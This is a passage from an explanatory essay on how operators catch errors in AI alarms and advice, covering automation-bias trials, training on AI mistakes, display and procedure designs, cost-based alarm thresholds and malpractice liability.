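That average covers all six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If the planted errors had no effect on the other three, scores on the cases with wrong advice were about 28 points lower. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

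The trial shows that the course was insufficient, but not whether it helped, because there were no untrained physicians for comparison. If wrong advice would have lowered untrained physicians' scores by 28 points on average, the course halved the harm. If it would have lowered them by 14, the course did nothing. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial, has the same limitation, because all 60 of its physicians had received AI training.

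The trial also had no group without AI. According to *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, both groups had ChatGPT and only the planted errors differed. As in the mammogram experiment, the gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. The result also doesn't separate misses from false alarms, since a wrong diagnosis is often a false alarm for one disease and a miss of another.

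The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than a baggage screener gets. The trial therefore doesn't show what such a course would achieve when people have only seconds, but it gives little reason for optimism. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of nudges for physicians using an LLM.

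People who know a little about AI may trust it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least AI background leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion. Automation bias was strongest among people with a little more background, and levelled off among those with the most. The study compared different people rather than the same people before and after a course, so it doesn't show that a short course makes anyone more trusting.

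### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students learn about military technology and some AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After they answered, a supposed AI or human analyst usually gave advice, and they could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, but participants didn't know this.

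In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are out of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

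The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in five practice rounds without a time limit, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist wrong advice. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill, so skill may still explain part of it.

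The two groups also took part three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task hadn't changed and most people still knew little about AI. They may be right, but the study has no comparable group of untrained people from 2025 to test this.

The cadets switched answers in 6.5% of rounds, compared with 11.6% for the public, so part of their resistance to wrong advice may be a general reluctance to change their answers. But that reluctance doesn't explain all of it, because the cadets also responded to what they were told about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

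It matters, then, whether the cadets also rejected more right advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and call this algorithm aversion. But the figures seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and about 45% of rounds had AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The public's figure covers 1,592 rounds, so it appears to include all of them. Only about half of the advice was right, so if people had rejected right advice in 45% of all these rounds, they would have rejected it nine times in ten. More likely, most of the people counted had already given the right answer and kept it.

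The study usefully tested people under a deadline of seconds. But it had no untimed rounds with advice, so it can't show whether the cadets' advantage grows or shrinks when they have to hurry. It also combines the two kinds of wrong advice, "enemy" for a friendly aircraft and "friendly" for an enemy one. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the study couldn't test omission errors when they received none.

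### Practising on the AI's mistakes

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus practice. Twenty-three engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid sounded an alarm and suggested a diagnosis, which the students could check against the system's readings. All of them were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, about half also encountered two faults that the aid didn't report, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

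In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked well for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% didn't notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training.

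For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed it. Practice made no difference this time. Students who had practised on misses had learned to watch the system while the aid was silent, but not to check what it told them. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it, as did some participants in the later experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

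Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which people who had met wrong diagnoses from the aid during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning. However, they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

Further work suggests that practising on only one kind of error can leave people badly prepared for another. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system, with an aid that was perfect, prone to misses or prone to wrong diagnoses. A week later, they took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the miss-prone aid were very likely to be misled when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than misses did. The training affected how much people trusted the aid, but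 these differences disappeared during the test.

Operators should therefore practise on each kind of error that their AI makes. That includes false alarms, which neither kind of practice covered, because something really had broken whenever the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Practice with an AI that is always right may do harm. Reviewers criticised the training of American Patriot missile crews for teaching them to trust the software. Some medical educators have started to combine instruction with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a chatbot.

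The evidence that practice helps is promising but limited. The result for the first missed fault comes from about ten students in each group. They had other tasks to do and had to notice a fault before it became critical, so they were under some time pressure, but the researchers didn't vary that pressure or require anyone to reject an alarm within seconds.

### Planting fake targets during real work

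Practice before people start a job may wear off, and an AI's real misses are too rare to refresh it. Airports can continue the practice during ordinary work through threat image projection. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener doesn't know which bags will have one. If the screener reports the weapon, they see a message that it was fake and then check the real bag as usual. If they clear the bag, they see a message that they missed a weapon image. The software records the result either way.

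This gives screeners feedback on the targets they miss, which ordinary work rarely does. It also makes targets less rare. When targets are rare, searchers adopt a strict threshold for reporting them. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to correct this without success, then found that a short period of practice worked if targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. People kept a more suitable threshold even after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Because the practice changed their threshold and not their ability to tell targets from non-targets, they should also have raised more false alarms.

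Airports could use the same method to measure how well screeners catch an AI's errors:

- A fake weapon without an alarm tests whether the screener catches a miss.
- A fake weapon with an alarm tests whether the screener accepts a true alarm.
- A harmless bag with an alarm tests whether the screener rejects a false one.

If screeners find fake weapons much more often when the AI raises an alarm than when it doesn't, and the weapons are equally visible, the AI is strongly influencing them. The airport also has to count how often screeners stop harmless bags, to tell whether they are good at spotting weapons or are just stopping more bags.

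The airport in the earlier example has little need to plant false alarms, because its scanner already produces thousands. If it instead planted 500 fake weapons, each with an alarm, among every 100,000 items, the share of alarms that mark a real or fake weapon would rise from 1.8% to 10.6%. At ten seconds each, the extra checks would take about an hour and a half.

Misses are much rarer, at about 1 in 9,500 items that raise no alarm. If the airport planted a fake weapon in one of every 500 such items, screeners would encounter a miss about 20 times as often. Planting fake weapons this way only works if screeners see the items that raise no alarm.

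Measuring one person's skill this way takes a long time. A screener who finds 60 of 100 planted misses could plausibly have a true detection rate of anywhere from about 50% to 70%. If one item in 500 is a planted miss, the screener would have to see 50,000 items to encounter 100 of them. An airport can pool results to learn much sooner how a whole team is doing, or whether an update to the AI has made its errors harder to catch.

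As in the laboratory, scores will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's real ones. Screeners may also learn to recognise pictures that the software has used before. Threat image projection trains people under the pressure of a real queue, but its fake weapons test how well they find weapons, so we can only infer that planted AI errors would teach people to catch real ones.

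A fake weapon on a screen does little harm because the software immediately reveals that it is fake, but a fake cardiac arrest or incoming missile could trigger a real response before anyone revealed it. Dispatch centres and air defence units would therefore have to plant such errors in exercises, where operators know that nothing is real and may be more alert than on an ordinary shift.

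## Which procedures and displays help operators catch errors?

Instead of training operators, an organisation can change the order in which they see information, what the screen shows them, or who makes the final check. These changes usually add time to every case, including the many the AI gets right. They are worthwhile only if they help enough on the few it gets wrong to justify the extra time.

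### Judging first and seeing the AI's answer second

People who see the AI's answer first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to make operators record their own answer before the AI's appears. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means using procedures that make people think before they can accept advice.

An early experiment supported the idea. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table combines these three forms of cognitive forcing:

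| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, although people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, because a 19-point gain on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong was nearly offset by a loss of about 5 points on the rest. The averages imply that on the meals the AI got right, people were correct about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. That loss may be due to chance, but if it is real, the same procedure would lower overall accuracy with an AI that is right 95% of the time. Forcing would then make sense only where the errors it helps people catch are much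 more serious than the ones it adds.

The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having operators judge before they see the AI's suggestion. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, which suggests that asking staff which display they like is a poor way to choose one.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The measures failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

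### An AI that broke down

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making their own judgment first helps people notice that an AI has stopped working. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and most of the others were residents. They listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, each with a picture of the sound, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

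The participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests. But the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

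Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the judge-first group got 52% right, about chance, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The judge-first group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so these participants were abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's. Participants worked at their own pace and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

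Only six of the 48 participants, three in each group, reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

The 96% figure may explain much of this. By the log-odds calculation, someone who believes it should defer to the AI in almost any disagreement unless they are very sure of their own answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest the figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The judge-first group became less confident in their initial answers even though their accuracy held up. Perhaps repeatedly committing to an answer and then seeing a supposedly excellent system contradict it made matters worse.

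That would explain any harm from judging first, but the harm isn't certain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the last block, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it, so the safer conclusion is that judging first didn't help. The mismatched pictures may also have confused people who would otherwise have trusted their ears. Of the AI's 20 errors, 12 were false alarms and eight were misses, but the published accuracy figures combine the two.

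### What judging first costs when the AI is good

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared answering before and after seeing the analysis of an AI that did well on its own. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the analysis first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher than the group that answered first.

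Judging first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the other order. Among physicians who followed the instructions on every case, the difference was about a minute and a half. That delay is acceptable in an eleven-minute diagnosis, but a baggage screener has to finish the whole decision in a fraction of that time. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's answers, so the trial is better evidence of how much time judging first adds than of how well it guards against errors.

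### Signals of which answers to doubt

In their later trial, Qazi and colleagues tested a signal that showed physicians which of ChatGPT-5.1's answers to doubt in each case. As in the earlier trial, the physicians had taken a course on language models. The 72 participants diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult the model's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light's colour. According to the trial registration by Qazi and colleagues, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange in between.

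Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Participants had about 75 minutes for the six cases, so a physician who saw a red light had time to think again, which can take much longer than reading the colour.

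The light can also be wrong. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, the same model that was supposedly giving the advice. This may not have mattered much in the trial, because the errors were planted, so the models were checking mistakes they hadn't made. In ordinary use, a model may well be confident about its own error, and the other two may make the same error.

Take again an AI that gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong. To keep things simple, the light is either red or green, and it wrongly turns red for 10% of the right recommendations:

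| The light turns red for | Wrong answers marked red | Wrong answers marked green | Share of green answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 20% of wrong answers | 10 | 40 | 4.5% |

In the second row, a green light gives the operator almost no information, because green recommendations are wrong nearly as often as recommendations overall (5%). But the light looks the same in both rows, and an operator who checks only the red recommendations in the second row will miss 40 of the 50 errors. Anyone who installs such a signal therefore has to measure how often it misses the AI's errors.

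A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give more useful confidence ratings. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 200 cases that penalised confident wrong answers and gave zero points for "I don't know". Gemini 3 Pro was right most often, but Claude Fable 5 led on the main score, which rewarded reliable and safe answers.

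People also don't always use a confidence rating. In the meal experiment, some people who saw the suggestion at once also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and they did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

### Explanations

An explanation should help an operator catch a wrong answer if the reason given is visibly bad, but a language model can write a plausible reason for a wrong answer as well as a right one. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of such explanations on 320 people recruited online. Participants read a short profile and judged whether a student had passed a class or whether a person earned above a certain income. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in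 a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral style. The extremely persuasive style seemed to put some people off. In an exploratory analysis, explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones, which would explain why accuracy stayed the same.

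Participants who read extremely persuasive explanations also took much longer to answer. Timing began only after the full text had appeared, so the actual delay was even longer.

Other work is more favourable to explanations. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation based on whether it is worth the effort. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of this research, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone.

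Time pressure favours explanations that an operator can check at a glance. For example, a red frame around a hair dryer shows a baggage screener what set off the alarm, and the screener can look at the object and dismiss the alarm. The screener wouldn't have time to read a paragraph about why the bag is suspicious.

### Alarms that show how likely a target is

Most alarms give only two messages, which hide the difference between a near-certain target and a borderline one. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, adds messages in between. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested one on 18 students who had nine seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag. The software was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of images, with six students at each level. Every student used both a two-message alarm and a graded alarm with four messages. This is how the graded version worked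 at the 90% level:

| Message | Images with a forbidden item (per 100) | Images without one (per 100) | Chance that the message is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 11% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% |

In theory, this should help a great deal. Six of the software's ten errors are among the 16 images with a middle message, so a screener who is short of time knows which images to focus on. At the 70% level, the middle messages cover 64 images and 24 of the 30 errors, which narrows the search much less.

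The results went the other way. At 90%, students had a d′ of 1.87 with the graded alarm, well below the software's 2.56, and about 2.8 with the two-message alarm. At 70% and 80%, the two formats did not differ significantly. Zhou concludes that designers should match an alarm's format to the system's reliability. That may be right, but the evidence at 90% comes from six students. Four messages may have been too many to interpret in nine seconds, since students also tended to find targets more slowly with the graded alarm at 90%. This difference, too, could be due to chance.

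The wording of the messages would also need to change for real bag screening. In the experiment, 30% of bags contained a forbidden item. If only 1 in 1,000 did, about 2% of "Danger" messages would be right.

### Moving the check to someone else

Under a mandatory secondary search, a colleague opens every bag that raises an alarm, and the hurried screener at the X-ray cannot clear it. This rule would have stopped screeners in the airport experiment from rejecting about half of the true alarms on bare explosives.

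The rule requires more time and staff. The scanner in the earlier example raises 5,085 alarms for every 100,000 items. If opening a bag takes two minutes, searching them all takes about 170 hours, compared with 14 hours for a ten-second look at each image. The rule also doesn't catch misses, and random searches of bags that raised no alarm won't find many. An airport that opened 1% of those bags would search about 950 and, on average, find a tenth of one target.

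A second reader who examines the whole case again can catch misses. If two readers each find 60% of the targets that the AI missed, and their own misses are independent, together they find 84%. If each also stops 5% of harmless items, together they stop almost 10%, unless a third person settles disagreements. But readers are often wrong on the same cases. For example, a second reader adds little if neither can recognise a bomb inside a laptop.

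The second reader, even if it is an AI, also has to work without seeing the first answer, because agreement influenced by that answer is very weak evidence that it is correct. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had entered them first, but only 3% of the time otherwise.

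Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than time-pressed physicians to notice that an AI has broken down, because they can track results across many patients. They would have useful data if physicians recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. Suppose physicians working alone classify 75% of heart sounds correctly, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with an AI that is 96% accurate on about 27% of cases, and with one that is always wrong on 75%. A single physician might attribute seven disagreements in ten to a bad day. A hospital that collected 240 first answers would expect about 65 disagreements if the AI were working, and would find about 180 if it were always wrong. So it may be worth having operators judge first on a sample of cases, even if doing so doesn't improve their own decisions.

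### Which measures fit which deadline

The table sorts the measures by the shortest deadline that they could realistically fit. It doesn't rank how well they work.

| Measure | Time it adds | Shortest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that every alarm means "hold" | Almost none for the operator | Seconds |
| A frame around the suspicious object | A glance | Seconds |
| A graded alarm or traffic light | A moment to read, longer to act on | Seconds, if there are few messages |
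| Judging first, simple yes-or-no tasks | A few seconds | Seconds, if the evidence arrives before the AI's answer |
| Judging first, complex cases | About a minute or more | Minutes |
| A written explanation | Reading and checking time | Minutes |
| A secondary search | Minutes for each alarm | Minutes |
| An independent second reader | A second full examination | Minutes if someone is standing by, otherwise hours |
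| Monitoring for a breakdown | None for each case, but many cases are needed | Hours or longer |

Answering before seeing the advice can be quick. Participants in the face-matching and aircraft experiments gave a first answer within about ten seconds and then saw the advice. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether answering first helped.

When an operator has only seconds to respond to an alarm, the most useful procedure may be one that gives them more time, though this doesn't help with misses. A screener can stop the belt, and a dispatcher can send an ambulance and recall it if the caller's answers rule out a cardiac arrest. The operator then has minutes to check the alarm, provided that the first step can be undone and uses few enough resources to take for every false alarm.

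## Where should the alarm threshold be set when one error costs more than the other?

An airport can practically stop the belt for every alarm only if alarms are fairly rare, and their number depends on the threshold. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) recommends using decision analysis to choose a threshold that suits the situation and purpose. The analysis takes only a few lines for a machine that acts alone.

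### A machine that acts alone

Suppose the machine estimates that an item is a target with probability p. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this rule to computer security, where analysts sort through alerts about possible attacks.

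The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 1 in 100 items rated at 1% are targets. The costs must also be consistent with each other, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows how to avoid economically incoherent ones. For example, someone who treats finding a weapon as lives gained and missing the same weapon as lives lost has counted those lives twice.

An equivalent form of the rule keeps the base rate separate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the item were a target than if it were harmless. The machine should raise an alarm when

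likelihood ratio > (C_FA / C_miss) × (share of harmless items / share of targets)

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that costs and base rates affect the threshold only through a single combined ratio. If targets become ten times rarer but also ten times as costly to miss, the threshold on the evidence hardly changes.

In the scanner example, 100 of 100,000 items are targets. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the scanner should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a target is above about 0.1%. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed 999/1,000, which is almost 1 because the rarity of targets nearly offsets the harm of missing one. Under the usual assumption that scores for targets and non-targets follow bell curves of equal width, the scanner finds about 93 targets at this setting and raises about 7,160 false alarms.

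The calculation also works backwards. Anyone who knows a machine's setting can work out which costs would make it the best one:

| Targets found (of 100) | False alarms | Best setting if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | about 100 | 9 false alarms |
| 90 | 4,995 | 590 false alarms |
| 98 | about 19,100 | 5,600 false alarms |

When an organisation sets an alarm threshold, it chooses how heavily to weigh misses against false alarms, even if it has never discussed the question. Herzog (2016) observes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision makers in health care are often unaware of this weighting, or unable or reluctant to state it. It is then unclear whether the weighting matches the values of the people affected.

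### When a person checks the alarms

Suppose the airport decides that a miss is as bad as 5,600 false alarms and changes the scanner from the second setting in the table to the third. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 98%, but discrimination stays the same, so the share of harmless items that the scanner flags also rises, from 5% to about 19%. The operators now receive about 19,200 alarms instead of 5,085, and the share that are real falls from 1.8% to 0.5%.

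At ten seconds each, the original alarms took about 14 hours to check. If the airport adds no staff, operators now have less than three seconds for each alarm. Suppose they confirmed 95% of true alarms before the change and confirm 85% after it. These two rates are invented, but they show what can go wrong:

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the scanner flags (of 100) | 90 | 98 |
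| True alarms that operators confirm | 95% | 85% |
| Targets that scanner and operators catch together | 85.5 | 83.3 |

At the lower threshold, the scanner flags eight more targets, but operators catch fewer overall. They catch 6.8 of those eight and miss nine others that they would have caught before. The lower threshold helps only if operators confirm more than 87% of true alarms, because they caught 85.5 targets before and the scanner now flags 98.

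This calculation assumes that nobody checks the items without an alarm. If someone did, a strict threshold would do less harm. It also assumes that operators confirm all flagged targets at the same rate, which probably overstates the benefit of the lower threshold. The scanner could not easily tell the eight additional targets from harmless items, and a person may struggle with them too. If operators confirmed only half of those eight, the total would fall to 80.5.

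If operators wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms at either setting, the extra false alarms also raise the number of harmless bags they stop from about 250 to about 960.

The cost rule fails when people check the alarms, because it treats each item separately and assumes every false alarm does the same harm. Each additional alarm leaves less time to check the others and makes all of them less believable, so operators may confirm fewer of the true ones.

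It is uncertain how far confirmation rates fall in practice. Airport screeners in one experiment accepted alarms roughly in proportion to how often they were real, but air traffic controllers who received more false alerts did not respond less to true ones. If operators kept confirming 95% of true alarms, the lower threshold would raise the total caught to 93.1 targets. The airport could try to maintain that rate by hiring enough people to keep the ten-second check. This would take about 39 more hours per 100,000 items, or roughly five hours for each additional target caught.

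Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic monitor that alerts a person, who then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alert. In their model, the machine and the person receive noisy, partly correlated evidence, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best detection and false alarm rates for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not give the best results for the machine and person together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can bring large gains.

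An airport therefore has to measure how many targets the scanner and its operators catch together at their actual working speed. It can't tell from a supplier's test of the scanner alone whether a lower threshold would help.

### What each error costs, and who pays

How much harm an error causes depends on how people respond to the alarm. In medicine, a miss can delay treatment until a disease is harder to cure. A false alarm that leads to another scan takes some time and money and causes some worry, but one that leads to chemotherapy can seriously harm a healthy person. A hospital should therefore require much less evidence to order a scan than to start treatment.

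Security staff can use the passenger risk scores that Scurich discusses to decide who goes through extra screening or who goes on a no-fly list, but a single threshold can't suit both uses. A harmless passenger flagged for extra screening loses a few minutes, while one put on a no-fly list may lose the ability to fly.

In air defence, both errors can kill within seconds. If a crew holds fire on an incoming missile, the people it protects may die, and if it fires on a friendly aircraft, it kills people on its own side. Suppose the missile would kill 20 people, the aircraft carries two, and only deaths count. Under the cost rule, the crew should fire if the probability of a missile is above 2/22, or about 9%.

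That figure is worryingly low, partly because the example leaves out possibilities such as the missile landing in an empty field or another battery shooting it down. Reaching even that figure can take strong evidence. If only 1 in 1,000 objects on the radar is a missile, a missile has to be about 100 times more likely than an aircraft to produce the evidence before the probability of a missile reaches 9%.

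A false alarm may be a worse error than a miss when the warning is of a nuclear attack, like the one Petrov received. A country that waits may lose the chance to launch its missiles before the attack arrives, but acting on a false warning could start a nuclear war. Under the cost rule, a country should retaliate only if it is nearly certain the attack is real.

The person who sets the threshold often isn't harmed by either error. False alarms at an airport delay passengers, while a missed bomb kills passengers and crew. A supplier that is blamed for misses but doesn't pay the staff who check false alarms has a reason to set the threshold low. In hospitals, unnecessary follow-up causes patients anxiety and discomfort, and everyone pays for it through higher health care costs, as the radiology researcher Grayson Baird points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers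 medical liability perception*.

The operator may also face blame or a lawsuit for an error. Radiologists don't agree on who should be legally responsible when an AI's result harms a patient. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

### How liability changes the operator's own threshold

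Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment, later tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether there was an AI, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

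In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI. That figure was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Jurors therefore judged the same mistake more harshly when the radiologist had gone against the AI's advice.

The cost rule shows how this could affect a radiologist's decisions. Suppose a radiologist thinks only about losing a lawsuit, and without AI regards a missed bleed as 50 times as costly as a needless follow-up scan. The radiologist should then order a scan whenever the probability of a bleed is above 2.0%. If the cost of a miss changes in line with the jurors' verdicts, that threshold falls to about 1.5% when the AI has found a bleed and rises to about 2.2% when it hasn't. (This assumes that the patient is equally likely to sue in every case.)

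The shift is fairly small in this example, but it adds to the weight that the AI's result deserves as evidence. It gives radiologists a reason to agree with the AI's alarms, whether true or false, and a weaker reason to agree when the AI raises no alarm. Bernstein and his colleagues suspected that the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment responded this way. If the hospital relies on radiologists to reject false alarms, fear of a lawsuit discourages them from doing so.

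The experiment measures the legal risk only of misses, because the jurors never judged a radiologist who had followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for needless tests. It also covers only cases that reach a jury, and most malpractice cases settle out of court.

Telling jurors about the AI's errors seems to help radiologists. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew how often the AI's "clear" results were wrong. Bernstein says people also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict an AI if they know it makes mistakes. A hospital that keeps good records of its AI's errors could therefore use those records to protect its staff in court as well as to set the threshold.

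How radiologists work with the AI also affects how jurors judge a miss. In a 2026 follow-up that Penn State describes, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The share was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

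Judging first may therefore protect radiologists in court, though the evidence that it helps them catch errors is mixed. A hospital might adopt it for the legal protection alone, and patients would then wait longer for results that are no more accurate. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

Experiments on treatment advice have found a similar preference for doctors who agree with an AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a study of 2,000 American adults from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021). They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because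 German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas lay jurors usually decide such cases in the United States.

Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who had suffered harm after receiving either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended one of the doses, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision:

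| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Give this dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Give the other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Give this dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Give the other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

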